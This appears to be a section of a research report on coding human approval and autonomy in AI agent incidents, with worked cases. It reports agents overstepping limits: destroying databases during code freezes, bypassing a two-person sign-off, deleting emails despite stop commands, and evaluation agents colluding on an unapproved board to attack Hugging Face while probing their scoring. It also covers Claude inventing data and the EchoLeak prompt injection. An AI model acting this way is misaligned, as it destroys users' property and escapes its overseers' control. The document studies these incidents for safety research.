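The table below matches Feng and colleagues' user-role levels with the three incident fields. The matches come from comparing the written definitions, not from having several teams code the same incidents. Some cells depend on facts that the row doesn't specify.

| How the person and the agent worked | User-role level (5 = most autonomous) | Registry label | Band | CSET level (1 = most autonomous) |
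|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person does the work, and the agent answers or suggests on request | 1 | Assistant | Low | 3 |
| The agent proposes each action and waits for approval every time | 1 or 2 | Approval-gated copilot | Low or high | 3 |
| The person and the agent divide the work, and the person can take over | 2 | Semi-autonomous | Low or high | 1 or 2 |
| The agent leads and asks about preferences, but doesn't need consent | 3 | Semi-autonomous | High | 1 or 2 |
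| The agent leads, asks before certain actions, and a person approves the harmful one | 4 | Approval-gated copilot | High | 3 |
| The agent leads, asks before certain actions, but does not ask before the harmful one | 4 | Semi-autonomous | High | 1 or 2 |
| The agent completes a delegated task with no way to ask anyone | 5 | Semi-autonomous | High | 1 or 2 |
| The agent runs continuously and chooses what to act on | 5 | Fully autonomous | High | 1 or 2 |

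Where the last column has "1 or 2", the level depends on whether somebody was watching and could have stopped the agent. Even Feng and colleagues' observer might qualify as CSET Level 2, since that role includes an off-switch.

Researchers can't use the table to convert one dataset into another automatically, because "semi-autonomous" appears beside four of the five user-role levels and the high band appears beside every CSET level. A coder usually has to go back to the reports to recode an incident on a different scale. Anyone storing codes from more than one scale should store the words as well as the numbers.

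### Where an agent that waits for approval belongs

An agent that waits for approval seems to get contradictory codes. It is Level 4 of 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale and in Wang and colleagues' high band, but it gets the second-lowest of Kumar and colleagues' four labels and plausibly CSET's least autonomous level. This is partly because people use "approval" both when a person must approve every action and when the agent works alone and asks only before certain actions.

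Suppose a developer asks an agent to clear out old test data, and the agent deletes a live customer database. If the developer had to approve every command, the scales mostly agree that autonomy was low. Feng and colleagues assign low autonomy to an agent that must consult its user before each action. Their Level 4 doesn't apply, because a Level 4 agent contacts the user only to resolve blockers. Kumar and colleagues would call the agent an "approval-gated copilot", and CSET would code it as Level 3, its lowest level. The difference between lowest and second lowest is small, because CSET has no separate level for systems that cannot act at all.

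Only Wang and colleagues' bands are unclear in this case. The developer is involved in each contribution, which fits the low band, but also approves what the agent proposes, which fits their definition of the high band. Their higher-autonomy cases include a lawsuit over GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, even though a developer had to accept each one, which suggests that they would sometimes choose the high band. Feng and colleagues use code completion to illustrate Level 1.

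Now suppose the agent worked alone and had to ask only before deletions, but wiped the database with a script that the tool didn't recognise as a deletion, so nobody approved the harmful action. All four codes are now towards the autonomous end: the user-role level is 4, the registry label is semi-autonomous, the band is high and the CSET level is 1 or 2.

The conflict remains if the agent did ask and the developer clicked "yes", believing that the database held only test data. Feng and colleagues' Level 4 and Wang and colleagues' high band still apply, because the agent led the task. But the deletion passed a confirmation step, which fits "approval-gated copilot", and a person actively chose it, which fits CSET Level 3. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule about the highest independent action, a coder might choose "semi-autonomous" despite the approval if the agent had already taken another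 consequential action by itself during the event.

Separating the two arrangements therefore resolves most of the clash but leaves a disagreement about what to code. Feng and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, describe the person's role in the task as a whole, while CSET's definition and the approval-gated label are easier to apply to a single action. Researchers need a code for the harmful action to study whether approval steps prevent harm, and a code for the person's role to study whether people are handing over larger tasks. A database can hold both, with one field for who led the task and another for whether the agent waited for consent before the harmful action.

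### Few levels or many

A short scale suits the available evidence better. NHTSA uses only two groups even though it can compel companies to report, and people coding software incidents from news articles have much less information. Many of the facts that separate finer levels, such as whether an agent asked an open question or only sought confirmation, are unlikely to become public. If coders have to choose between Levels 3 and 4 without those facts, they will rely on what they know about the product.

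Finer scales also leave fewer records at each level. Of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main analysis, only 25 are labeled approval-gated. Two of these come from attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, and the other 23 are vulnerability disclosures or research demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues consider those numbers too small for a precise adjusted comparison. Splitting the 25 further, by whether the person approved every action or only some, would leave almost nothing to compare.

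However, a short scale can remove the distinction a researcher most wants to study. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their high band includes both users who approve a plan before the agent starts and users who see only a summary afterwards. Only the first group could have prevented the harm by rejecting the plan. Detailed codes are also easy to merge later, whereas splitting a broad category means rereading every report in it.

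That last argument holds only if the detailed codes are accurate. Merging categories removes a coding error when the right and wrong codes fall in the same group. Confusing "semi-autonomous" with "fully autonomous" no longer matters once both are coded as high, but mistaking approval of every command for occasional approval may still move an incident from low to high. Detailed codes also look more certain than they are when a spreadsheet doesn't distinguish documented levels from guesses.

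A sensible compromise for coding-agent incidents is to code the harmful action in three categories: it needed a person's consent, it went ahead while a person was watching and could stop it, or it went ahead with no such oversight. These categories are close to CSET's levels, but they use words instead of reversed numbers and explicitly cover agents that carry out an action after approval. Coders also need to be able to record a partial answer. A report may show that nobody approved a deletion but not whether anybody was watching, and "no approval, supervision unknown" is more accurate than a guess between the last two categories. Feng and colleagues' five levels make more sense for a company that codes its own incidents from complete session logs, which include the agent's questions and the user's answers.

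## Reading public accounts for evidence of human approval

To choose among the three categories for a harmful action, a coder needs to know whether a person approved it. Public accounts seldom state this directly. A news story may report that a developer "let" an agent fix a bug, or that the agent acted "without permission", but either phrase could describe several arrangements.

### Four questions about approval

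It helps to break "was there human approval?" into smaller questions:

1. Did an approval step exist for this kind of action?
2. Did it trigger before the harmful act?
3. Did a person consent to that act?
4. Did that person have the time and information to judge it?

Wang and colleagues list several ways an approval step can fail, and these match the questions well. The step may not cover the operation that matters, so the answer to the first question is no. The agent may skip the step. The agent may inherit the approval rights of the person it works for, so the system records consent that nobody gave. Or approval may become routine, so that somebody agrees without judging the request.

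A person can also consent without an approval step. A developer who types "delete the customers table" has chosen that act, even if the software runs the command without asking. In this case, the coder should answer no to the first question and yes to the third.

A user who agrees to a task has not agreed to everything the agent does to complete it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated checker that decides whether the company's coding agent, Claude Code, may go ahead with a proposed action. Anthropic tested the checker on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated something else the user had said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes,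 has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Approving one action also doesn't mean approving a similar one later. People who code incidents from news stories can easily make the same mistakes.

The fourth question matters because people approve prompts they have barely read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic used the result to argue for asking users less often. Even with these limitations, the experiment suggests that a recorded approval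 is weak evidence that anyone considered the command.

Even a careless approval should count as approval in the autonomy field. If coders recorded every hasty approval as "no approval", readers could never tell from the data that approval steps fail. Coders should record doubts about the person's judgement in a separate note.

### What each kind of source can settle

| Source | What it can often settle | What it usually leaves open | The author's interest |
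|---|---|---|---|
| User's post or screenshots | What the user typed, and whether a prompt appeared | Which settings were active; what happened outside the screenshots | Wants redress or sympathy, and may leave out an approval they regret |
| Company statement | How the approval step works, and sometimes how the account was set up | What the user saw and understood | Wants to protect the product and limit liability |
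| Press report | What each side claims | Anything its sources did not witness | Wants a strong story; unnamed sources may have grievances |
| Court or regulator's document | The first three questions, if it contains findings or logs | Much of this, if it is only a complaint | Litigants argue their own side; regulators keep to their remit |
| Independent investigation with logs | The first three questions, and how long the person had to decide | What the person understood; activity outside the logs | Often needs the company's cooperation to get access |
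| Agent's own explanation | None of the questions by itself | All four | Has no stake, but responds to the user's prompting |

Atherton and McGregor warn that a primary source can be authoritative about what an institution did but "self-protective about responsibility". They tell editors to ask whether a source is the developer, the deployer, the harmed party, an opponent or a journalist. If a company admits an event but disputes the cause, editors should state the admitted event plainly and use cautious wording for the rest. If a case is settled without an admission, the underlying claim remains an allegation.

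Statements that go against their author's interest deserve more weight. A developer who writes "I clicked yes without reading it" is more believable on that point than one who insists that no prompt appeared. Similarly, a vendor's admission that its tool never showed an approval prompt is stronger evidence than its assurance that the tool always shows one.

Logs are the best evidence, but they can still be misread. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to classify nearly a million individual agent actions, and Claude judged that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. When researchers checked these classifications, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but that it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. A transcript may contain a person's words, such as a customer message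 that the agent is sorting, without that person directing anything. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. It also acknowledges that it may miss some human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't observe.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

On their first page, Wang and colleagues quote the Replit agent's statement that it had deleted the database "without permission". They also quote the Cursor agent that erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, which wrote "I violated every principle I was given". Such statements are weaker evidence than a human confession, though readers tend to find them persuasive because they resemble one. People believe a confession largely because the speaker risks losing something by making it, such as a job or reputation, and an agent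 has neither.

A language model writes its explanation after the event by continuing a conversation that may well include an angry user's version of what went wrong, and agreement is a likely continuation. The conversation may still contain the model's earlier commands, but it won't necessarily contain the product's permission settings. The model's account of why it chose a command may be a plausible story composed afterwards. The Replit agent was apparently wrong about something easier to check when it claimed that nobody could reverse the deletion.

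Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's own messages from what their checker reads, so that false claims in them, such as that the user had "implicitly approved" an action earlier, could not lead to a bad decision. When they included those messages along with the results of the agent's tools, the checker did worse on their test of actions that went too far. The test does not separate the effect of the messages from that of the tool results, but it gives coders little reason to trust an agent's account of who approved what.

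An agent's confession is still useful as a lead. If the agent names a command or quotes a rule, the coder can look for either in a log or screenshot. In the Replit case, the agent's phrase "without permission" adds little to Lemkin's own account, which describes his instructions, not an approval step.

### How much the sources leave out

The registry that Kumar and colleagues built provides the clearest measure of how much public accounts leave out. Of its 487 records, 390 (80%) lack control outcomes, meaning what happened to any safeguard during the event, and all 487 lack information on which tools the agent could use. Safeguards include filters and access limits as well as approval steps, so public evidence about human approval in particular is probably even scarcer.

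When an account doesn't mention a safeguard, their codebook treats it as unknown. This is especially important because the omissions aren't random. A user who approved a disastrous command has a reason not to mention it, and a reporter who doesn't know that coding agents have permission modes won't ask which one was on. If coders read silence as "no approval", they will overstate how often agents act alone.

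The registry's autonomy coding is less cautious. All 336 records in the main analysis carry one of the four autonomy labels, and none is marked unknown. Kumar and colleagues can defend this because they code the independent action that the source shows. But a reader who sees "semi-autonomous" can't tell whether a source reported that nobody approved the action or simply never mentioned approval. The registry's confidence ratings (457 records high, 30 medium) don't help with this, because they apply to the sourcing of the whole record.

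### Why a product's default does not reveal the setting

When the reports don't say whether a human approved the agent's actions, a coder who relies on the default setting in the product's documentation may be wrong, because the user may have changed it. Claude Code is a useful example because Anthropic has published both its permission modes and data on how people use them.

| Setting | What happens before a command runs | Did a person consent to the command? |
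|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The agent waits for the user | Yes, if the command ran |
| Pre-approved list | Listed commands run at once, and others wait | Only if the command was not on the list |
| Automatic checker | A second model allows or blocks the command | Only if the agent also asked the user |
| No prompts | The command runs at once | No |

The last column assumes that the user's instructions didn't name the act. It also depends on how broad a pre-approved list is, because a rule that allows any Python program permits almost anything, far more than a rule that allows a code formatter. With the automatic checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, many actions run without a person seeing them first. If a report describes a command as "approved" by a safety check, the coder has to find out whether a person or a model approved it. Auto mode can still involve people, because the agent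 may ask for permission after a block, and the product returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Claude Code's default has changed. It used to ask for approval each time, but on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, unless the user or an administrator had fixed another setting. Enterprise customers and developers who use Claude through its API still had to opt in at first. Someone coding an incident would therefore need the date, the plan and any administrator's policy just to identify the default.

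Even a correctly identified default is a poor guide to which settings people use. Anthropic's February study covered a period when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. According to Anthropic's August announcement, 25% of interactive sessions in June 2026 started with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking. The February and June figures measure different things, so they don't form a trend, and all of them come from Anthropic's own data on a single product.

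A coder who assumed manual approval for every Claude Code session in June 2026 would have been wrong at least a quarter of the time. The error could be larger for incidents, because incidents are not a random sample of sessions. If sessions without approval prompts were three times as likely as others to end in a reported incident, they would account for half of reported incidents despite making up only a quarter of all sessions.

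Serious damage is also not reliable evidence that nobody approved the action. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those using manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Some serious harm therefore happens while a person is approving actions. The difference doesn't establish that auto mode is safer, because people who choose different modes may do different work.

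A person may still be watching when an agent's actions are approved automatically. In the February study, experienced users approved more automatically than new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. If a coder knows only that automatic approval was on, they can rule out an approval prompt but should leave supervision unknown.

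### The Kiro outage: two accounts that answer different questions

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in December 2025. The Financial Times's *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had allowed the Kiro agent to make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* quotes a senior AWS employee from that report, who said that engineers let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

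Amazon rejected this account and blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave an engineer too much access. It argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual action. A spokesperson told The Stack that the incident was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action", and that users configure which actions it can take.

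The two sides disagree mainly about blame. Excessive access explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not whether anybody agreed to the deletion, and both accounts could be true. The sentence about Kiro's default describes the product as shipped, not what the engineer had configured or whether a prompt appeared that day. A coder who entered "human in the loop" based on that sentence would be recording an approval step that may not have happened.

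The Financial Times account has gaps too. "Allowed to make changes" suggests consent to the task. "Without intervention" probably means nobody approved the deletion, but it could also mean nobody took over the work by hand. Wang and colleagues present the bypassed two-person sign-off as fact. Because Amazon disputes the wider account, a coder who relies on their summary should trace that detail to its source and attribute it.

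Further coverage adds little independent evidence. GeekWire sets Amazon's rebuttal beside the newspaper's claims. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never published its internal report on the cause. It also says the Financial Times report noted a "user error" with Kiro, although that was Amazon's explanation. A coder who counted these articles as separate confirmations would mostly be counting the same four people and Amazon again.

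The coder can infer from this evidence that nobody approved the deletion itself. It is not known what settings Kiro had that day or whether an engineer was watching.

### The GTG-1002 campaign: share of work and points of decision

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic attributed a spying operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The company said the group had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations. It estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the campaign, with people intervening at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each hacking operation.

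The percentage of the work done by the agent is almost useless for coding approval, because an agent could do 99% of the work and still wait for consent before every theft. The points where humans made decisions are better evidence. According to Anthropic, the human operators authorised the move from scouting to active attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of which data to take. If so, a person consented to the data theft, even though the agent led most of the work and took many smaller steps alone. The attackers' consent counts because an autonomy field records whether a person chose the act, not whether the choice was a good one.

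Outside security researchers criticised the report for omitting the technical indicators that would let others check it, and some doubted that the operation was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. Anthropic also didn't explain in the report how it measured the share of work, so outsiders can't recalculate it. It first announced that the attack made thousands of requests per second, but later corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

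Anthropic's interests are mixed, because the misuse of its product was embarrassing but the story also advertised the model's abilities and the company's skill at detecting attackers. The report includes the less flattering detail that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results. This suggests people may have done more than the decision points alone imply. A coder can record human approval of the data theft as stated by Anthropic, with a note that the claim comes from a single investigator and that outsiders have not been able to verify it.

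### The Hugging Face intrusion: a code that changed over weeks

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July 2026, three days after the attack ended. A victim can describe what happened on its own systems, but it can't see whether a person on the attacking side approved each step. At this stage a coder should have answered "unknown" to all four questions, however automated the activity looked.

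On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. Once this became public, a coder could reasonably infer that nobody had approved the attack, since OpenAI had no evident motive to break into another company. But this inference relied on motive, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in people believing it.

On 26 August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation which reported that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation was scored.

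METR's findings make "no approval" a much stronger inference, because it now rests on records of the agents' conduct instead of OpenAI's likely motives. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, so if anyone was monitoring the evaluation, they apparently didn't recognise the attack in time to stop it. A database that kept only its July entry would still list the approval questions as unknown, and one that overwrote the entry without dating the change would hide how the evidence developed.

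### Stated, inferred or unknown

An autonomy code needs a grade for the evidence behind it. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) is a useful precedent. Its annotators link each label to passages in the incident reports, mark it "known" or "potential", and explain their reasoning in a comment. Even expert annotators marked about half of the labels on the first 41 incidents as only "potential".

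Pittaras and McGregor let annotators draw on similar past incidents and general expertise when classifying technical causes. That is too permissive for coding human approval, because coders would assume that each user had the usual settings. The grades below are stricter.

| Grade | What the coder needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A source in a position to know describes the point in this event, and the coder can quote it | A published session log records the user clicking "yes" to the deletion |
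| Inferred | Facts about this event make one answer much more likely than the others, and the coder writes down the reasoning | The only person with access was asleep when the agent ran the command |
| Unknown | Anything less, including silence | An article describes a deletion and never mentions a prompt |

Coders should grade each of the four approval questions separately. The autonomy code then takes the weakest grade among the answers it depends on. For example, if a log shows that no prompt appeared but the coder has only inferred that nobody was watching, the code "no oversight" is graded as inferred.

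"Stated" means that someone has made the claim, not that it has been proven, so the record should name whoever made it and note any dispute. If two sources in a position to know contradict each other and no log or document settles the matter, the answer is unknown. A dispute about blame, as in the Kiro case, doesn't count as a contradiction about approval.

Product defaults, marketing copy, similar incidents and an agent's unsupported confession can suggest where to look, but a coder should never change an answer from "unknown" because of them. The same applies to vague wording such as "autonomous agent" in a headline or "the engineer used AI to fix the bug", since neither phrase shows whether a person approved the agent's action.

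Every grade should include a date and the latest source the coder consulted. When a log, court filing or company correction appears, the coder should reopen the approval questions it affects and keep the earlier answers visible. The AI Incident Database's optional editor's note is a suitable place to explain the reasoning behind an inferred answer, since Atherton and McGregor already use it for uncertainties that a later editor couldn't reconstruct.

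## Assigning a code: a procedure and five worked incidents

A coder who picks a level first will usually find a sentence somewhere in the reports to support it. It is safer to settle the facts of the event in a fixed order and leave the level until near the end:

1. Fix the harmful act.
2. Find the last human input before it.
3. Answer the four approval questions.
4. Find out whether anyone could watch the act and stop it.
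5. Assign a level, or a range of levels.
6. Record the evidence grade, the sources and the date.

### Choices at each step

In most incidents, several actions could count as the harmful act. In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch while working in the staging environment, which is used for testing. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The harmful act could be the search, the use of the token or the deletion.

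The best act to code is the last thing the agent did without which the loss would not have happened. At PocketOS, that was the delete request. If an agent repeats the same act, for example by deleting one email after another, the coder should treat the run as one act, code its start, and note what people did while it continued. Choosing the earliest mistake instead suits an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat, but coders will often disagree about which mistake came first. Coding the most independent act in the event, as Kumar and colleagues do, avoids that disagreement, but the level may then come from an act that had little to do with the loss. For example, an agent might post a harmless status message without asking and then wait for consent before a disastrous deletion.

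The last human input is the latest message, click or change of settings by someone in charge of the agent. It is easy to find in a log, but it may be only "thanks, carry on". An earlier message about the act itself is better evidence of consent, so it's worth quoting both. Text that the agent merely reads doesn't count, even if a person wrote it. For example, an attacker who plants instructions in an email isn't in charge of the agent that opens it. According to the AI Incident Database page on CSET's taxonomy, autonomy likewise doesn't depend on whether a system's input came from a person or a machine. The GTG-1002 hackers' approvals counted because the hackers were running the agent.

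To save time on a large backlog, a coder can stop answering the approval questions once it is clear whether a person consented, because that answer affects the level most. Answering all four takes longer but lets a later researcher see why an approval step failed. Coders should also note which system each answer concerns. At PocketOS, Cursor could have required approval before sending the command, and Railway could have required it before running the command. Crane writes that Railway had no confirmation step, but he doesn't describe Cursor's settings.

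A coder needs to answer separately whether a person was watching the system and whether a person could stop it. One of CSET's two wordings of Level 2 requires a person to observe the system, while the other requires only that a person be able to. The stricter wording suits a record of what happened during the incident, and the looser one suits a record of how people set up the work. The means of stopping the system also has to work. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an Australian telecoms company's incident-management bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

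Coders are tempted to enter the likelier level instead of a range because a single level is easier to count. But a range shows that a fact is missing, and analysts can still use it by calculating their results under both extremes. Kumar and colleagues did this for causal role, where they had flagged 113 records as debatable. Among records in which the agent acted, 33% involved realized harm under their labels. Reassigning every contested record to make that share as low or as high as possible gave 27% and 42%.

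A coder should use a range only when facts are missing. If the facts are clear but a definition can be read two ways, the coder should choose one reading, write it into the codebook and apply it to every incident, because new evidence can't narrow a range that comes from an ambiguous definition.

The last step, which is mostly clerical, is to quote the words that support each answer in the record. A link is not enough, because posts disappear and news sites edit their articles. If the coder read a copy of a source rather than the original, the coder should note that too.

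### A completed template

The PocketOS deletion is a good test because the main account is detailed but leaves out two facts that matter.

| Field | Entry | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | AI Incident Database no. 1469, 24 April 2026 | Stated |
| Harmful act | The agent's request to Railway to delete a storage volume | Stated |
| Last human input | The request for a routine staging task; exact words unknown | Inferred |
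| Did an approval step exist? | Railway: no | Stated |
| | Cursor: unknown | Unknown |
| Did it trigger before the act? | Railway: not applicable | – |
| | Cursor: unknown | Unknown |
| Did a person consent to the act? | No | Inferred |
| Did that person have time and information to judge? | Not applicable | – |
| Was anyone watching? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Could a watcher have stopped the act? | No; the deletion took nine seconds | Inferred |
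| Code for the harmful act | No approval, no usable oversight | Inferred |
| Who led the task? | The agent | Inferred |
| Sources | Crane's post on X, from a copy dated 26 April 2026 | – |
| Coded on | 7 October 2026 | – |
| Reopen if | Cursor's session log or approval settings become public | – |

The answer on consent is only "inferred" because Crane's statement that the agent decided on the deletion "entirely on its own initiative" doesn't rule out a developer clicking "run" when the command appeared. Crane would have had a reason to leave that out. But he criticises Cursor for advertising human approval of privileged operations, which would be an odd complaint if a colleague had just approved this one. The agent also wrote "you never asked me to delete anything", but an agent's confession isn't enough to raise the grade.

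The coder can assign a code without knowing whether a developer was watching, because even an attentive developer could hardly have stopped a single request that finished in nine seconds. The search for the token may have taken longer, though. If a log shows that a developer had a minute to notice the agent taking a credential from an unrelated file, the coder should reconsider whether oversight was possible.

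### Hard cases

When a person approves a plan and the agent then runs a harmful command that nobody approved separately, the coder should compare the command with the plan. If the plan included "delete the old customers table" and the agent deleted that table, the person consented to the deletion. If the plan was only to "tidy up the database", the person agreed to a task and the agent chose to delete the table. Treating every approved plan as consent would be simpler, but it would give a vague plan the same code as a precise one. Both cases fall in Wang and colleagues' high band, so the distinction doesn't affect the code under their scheme.

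The person must also have had a chance to reject the plan. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a Level 3 agent submits its plan for review, but a Level 4 agent displays it only for transparency. A news report that the user "saw the plan" could describe either level. A planning mode may also fail. Crane writes that a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Plan Mode was enforced in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite an explicit instruction to halt.

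A user who approves a prompt without reading it has still consented, and coders should record any doubt about that consent in their answer to the fourth approval question. A user has not consented to an act that the prompt misdescribed, such as a command that erases the drive when the prompt said "clear the cache".

Amazon's Kiro agent reportedly inherited an engineer's access and so bypassed a two-person sign-off. The coder should record that an approval step existed, that the agent bypassed it, and that nobody consented. The autonomy field concerns the choice to act, not the authority to act, so this coding holds even if the engineer delegated that authority along with the task. If the engineer had told Kiro to delete the environment, one person would have consented, even though the company's rules required two.

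Agents increasingly start other agents, and one may approve another's commands. Only a person's approval counts, so the coder should trace the chain back to the last person in it. If a developer started a coordinating agent, which then started a second agent and approved the second agent's deletion command, no person approved the deletion.

Coding each agent in the chain separately helps engineers find which agent failed, but it requires logs and produces several codes for one harm. It is more practical to assign one code to the harmful act and note how many agents stood between it and the last person. Wang and colleagues expect the length of the chain to affect what kind of failure occurs. The second agent may run under different permission settings from the first, so the coder needs the settings of the agent that did the damage.

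An instruction not to act may have no technical force, as Crane concluded about the safety rules in his own project. The coder should therefore answer "no" to whether an approval step existed, unless something else made the agent wait. The instruction is still valuable evidence about consent, because it shows that the user had refused the act in advance. It shouldn't raise the autonomy level, because an agent that ignores a prohibition is under no less human control when it acts than an agent that was never given one.

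### Five incidents on four scales

Codes marked "published" come from the researchers who designed the scale. The others come from applying the written definitions to the public accounts. CSET stopped coding in June 2024, before any of these events, so its column has no published codes.

| Incident | CSET level (1 = most autonomous) | Registry label | Band | User-role level (5 = most autonomous) |
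|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database deletion, July 2025 | 1 or 2 | Semi-autonomous (published) | High (published) | 3 |
| PocketOS database deletion, April 2026 | 1 | Semi-autonomous | High (published) | 3 or 4 |
| OpenClaw email deletion, February 2026 | 1 | Semi-autonomous or fully autonomous | High (published) | 3 or 4 |
| Operator egg purchase, 2025 | 1 or 2 | Semi-autonomous | High (published) | 2 (published, for the product) |
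| EchoLeak demonstration, 2025 | 1 | Assistant (published) | Low | 1 (published, for the product) |

**Replit.** Jason Lemkin's company, SaaStr, published its own account in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. Lemkin had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app by telling the agent what he wanted. During a code freeze, the agent got empty results from a database query and ran destructive commands. The preview version of the app shared a database with the live one, so the commands erased 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

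The harmful act is the set of destructive commands. Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes, and SaaStr writes that enforcing a true code freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". These accounts, both from the harmed party, support "no approval step" and "no consent". The evidence comes largely from Lemkin, who posted images that TechTarget describes as what appeared to be screenshots of his chat with the agent.

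Nobody approved the deletion, which rules out CSET Level 3. The choice between Levels 1 and 2 depends on whether Lemkin was watching, which SaaStr doesn't mention. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent admitted running the commands when questioned. This suggests Lemkin found out afterwards, but he could have had the session open the whole time.

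CSET's short name for Level 1 is "fully autonomous", so the same deletion may be fully autonomous under CSET's scale and semi-autonomous in the registry. The two codes don't conflict, since CSET asks whether anyone was overseeing the system at the time, while Kumar and colleagues chose their label because Lemkin had delegated the task. On the user-role scale, Level 3 fits best because Lemkin steered the agent through messages and feedback. At Level 4, he would have been able to choose which actions needed his approval.

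**PocketOS.** The completed template gives CSET Level 1, because no one approved the deletion or could realistically have interrupted it. The registry label is "semi-autonomous" because a person had assigned the task, as in the Replit case. Unlike the CSET code, this label wouldn't change if a log showed that a developer was watching, because the registry's definition doesn't include supervision.

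The user-role level is less certain because Feng and colleagues classify an agent by how its developers designed it to work with its user, and Crane doesn't say how his team had configured Cursor. Levels 1 and 2 are unlikely because the agent was handling the task alone. Level 5 leaves the user only an off-switch, but Crane could also message the agent, as he did when he asked it to explain the deletion.

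TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent had permission to operate with production-level access. Crane says his team created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete anything. These accounts disagree about access, but neither establishes whether Cursor had to ask before running a command, so neither changes the code. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* mentions that the data was later recovered, which affects the incident's severity but not the agent's autonomy. It also advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

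**OpenClaw.** A director of alignment at Meta was using an agent built on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, when the agent began deleting emails in bulk from her Gmail inbox. According to Wang and colleagues, she saw this and repeatedly told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. By the time she got to her computer and ended the process there, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

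Her stop commands came after the deletions had begun, so they don't count as the last human input before the act. They are good evidence that she hadn't agreed to the deletions, although Wang and colleagues don't describe her original request. Neither of the remaining CSET levels fits well. Level 1 is for systems without simultaneous oversight, but she was watching. Her commands had no effect, so the event also doesn't clearly meet the Level 2 requirement that a person can override the system in real time. Level 1 is the better code if the codebook requires a stop that works from where the person is, since watching alone couldn't save the emails. If the codebook counts any eventual shutdown, the event belongs at Level 2.

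The registry label depends on what she asked the agent to do, and that request is missing. If she asked it to tidy her inbox once, the label is "semi-autonomous". If it was managing her mail continuously and choosing what to act on, "fully autonomous" is more accurate. In practice, she could control the agent only by ending the process, which resembles the off-switch at user-role Level 5. But Feng and colleagues code the design, and a design that accepts messages from the user suggests Level 3 or 4. The scale cannot record that this control failed.

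**Operator.** The journalist asked OpenAI's Operator only for information, on where to find cheap eggs. The harmful act was the purchase, which he said the agent made "all on its own". His words support "no consent" at the "stated" grade. Wang and colleagues don't say whether a confirmation step existed or failed to appear. Their sources on agents that must ask before acting include OpenAI's system card for Operator, a safety document published with the product. The card is evidence of how OpenAI designed Operator, but not of what happened during this purchase.

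Of the five incidents, Operator has the widest gap between published codes, because Feng and colleagues classified the product and Wang and colleagues coded the event. The registry's rule also applies to the event, so an unapproved purchase within a delegated task is coded "semi-autonomous". The CSET code again depends on whether the user was watching, which is unknown. If he was following the browser session and could have intervened before checkout, the code is Level 2.

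**EchoLeak** gets almost opposite codes under the registry and CSET. The harmful act is the request through which Copilot leaked private data, and the last human input is the user's ordinary question to Copilot. The attacker wasn't in charge of Copilot, so the instructions in the attacker's crafted email don't count as consent.

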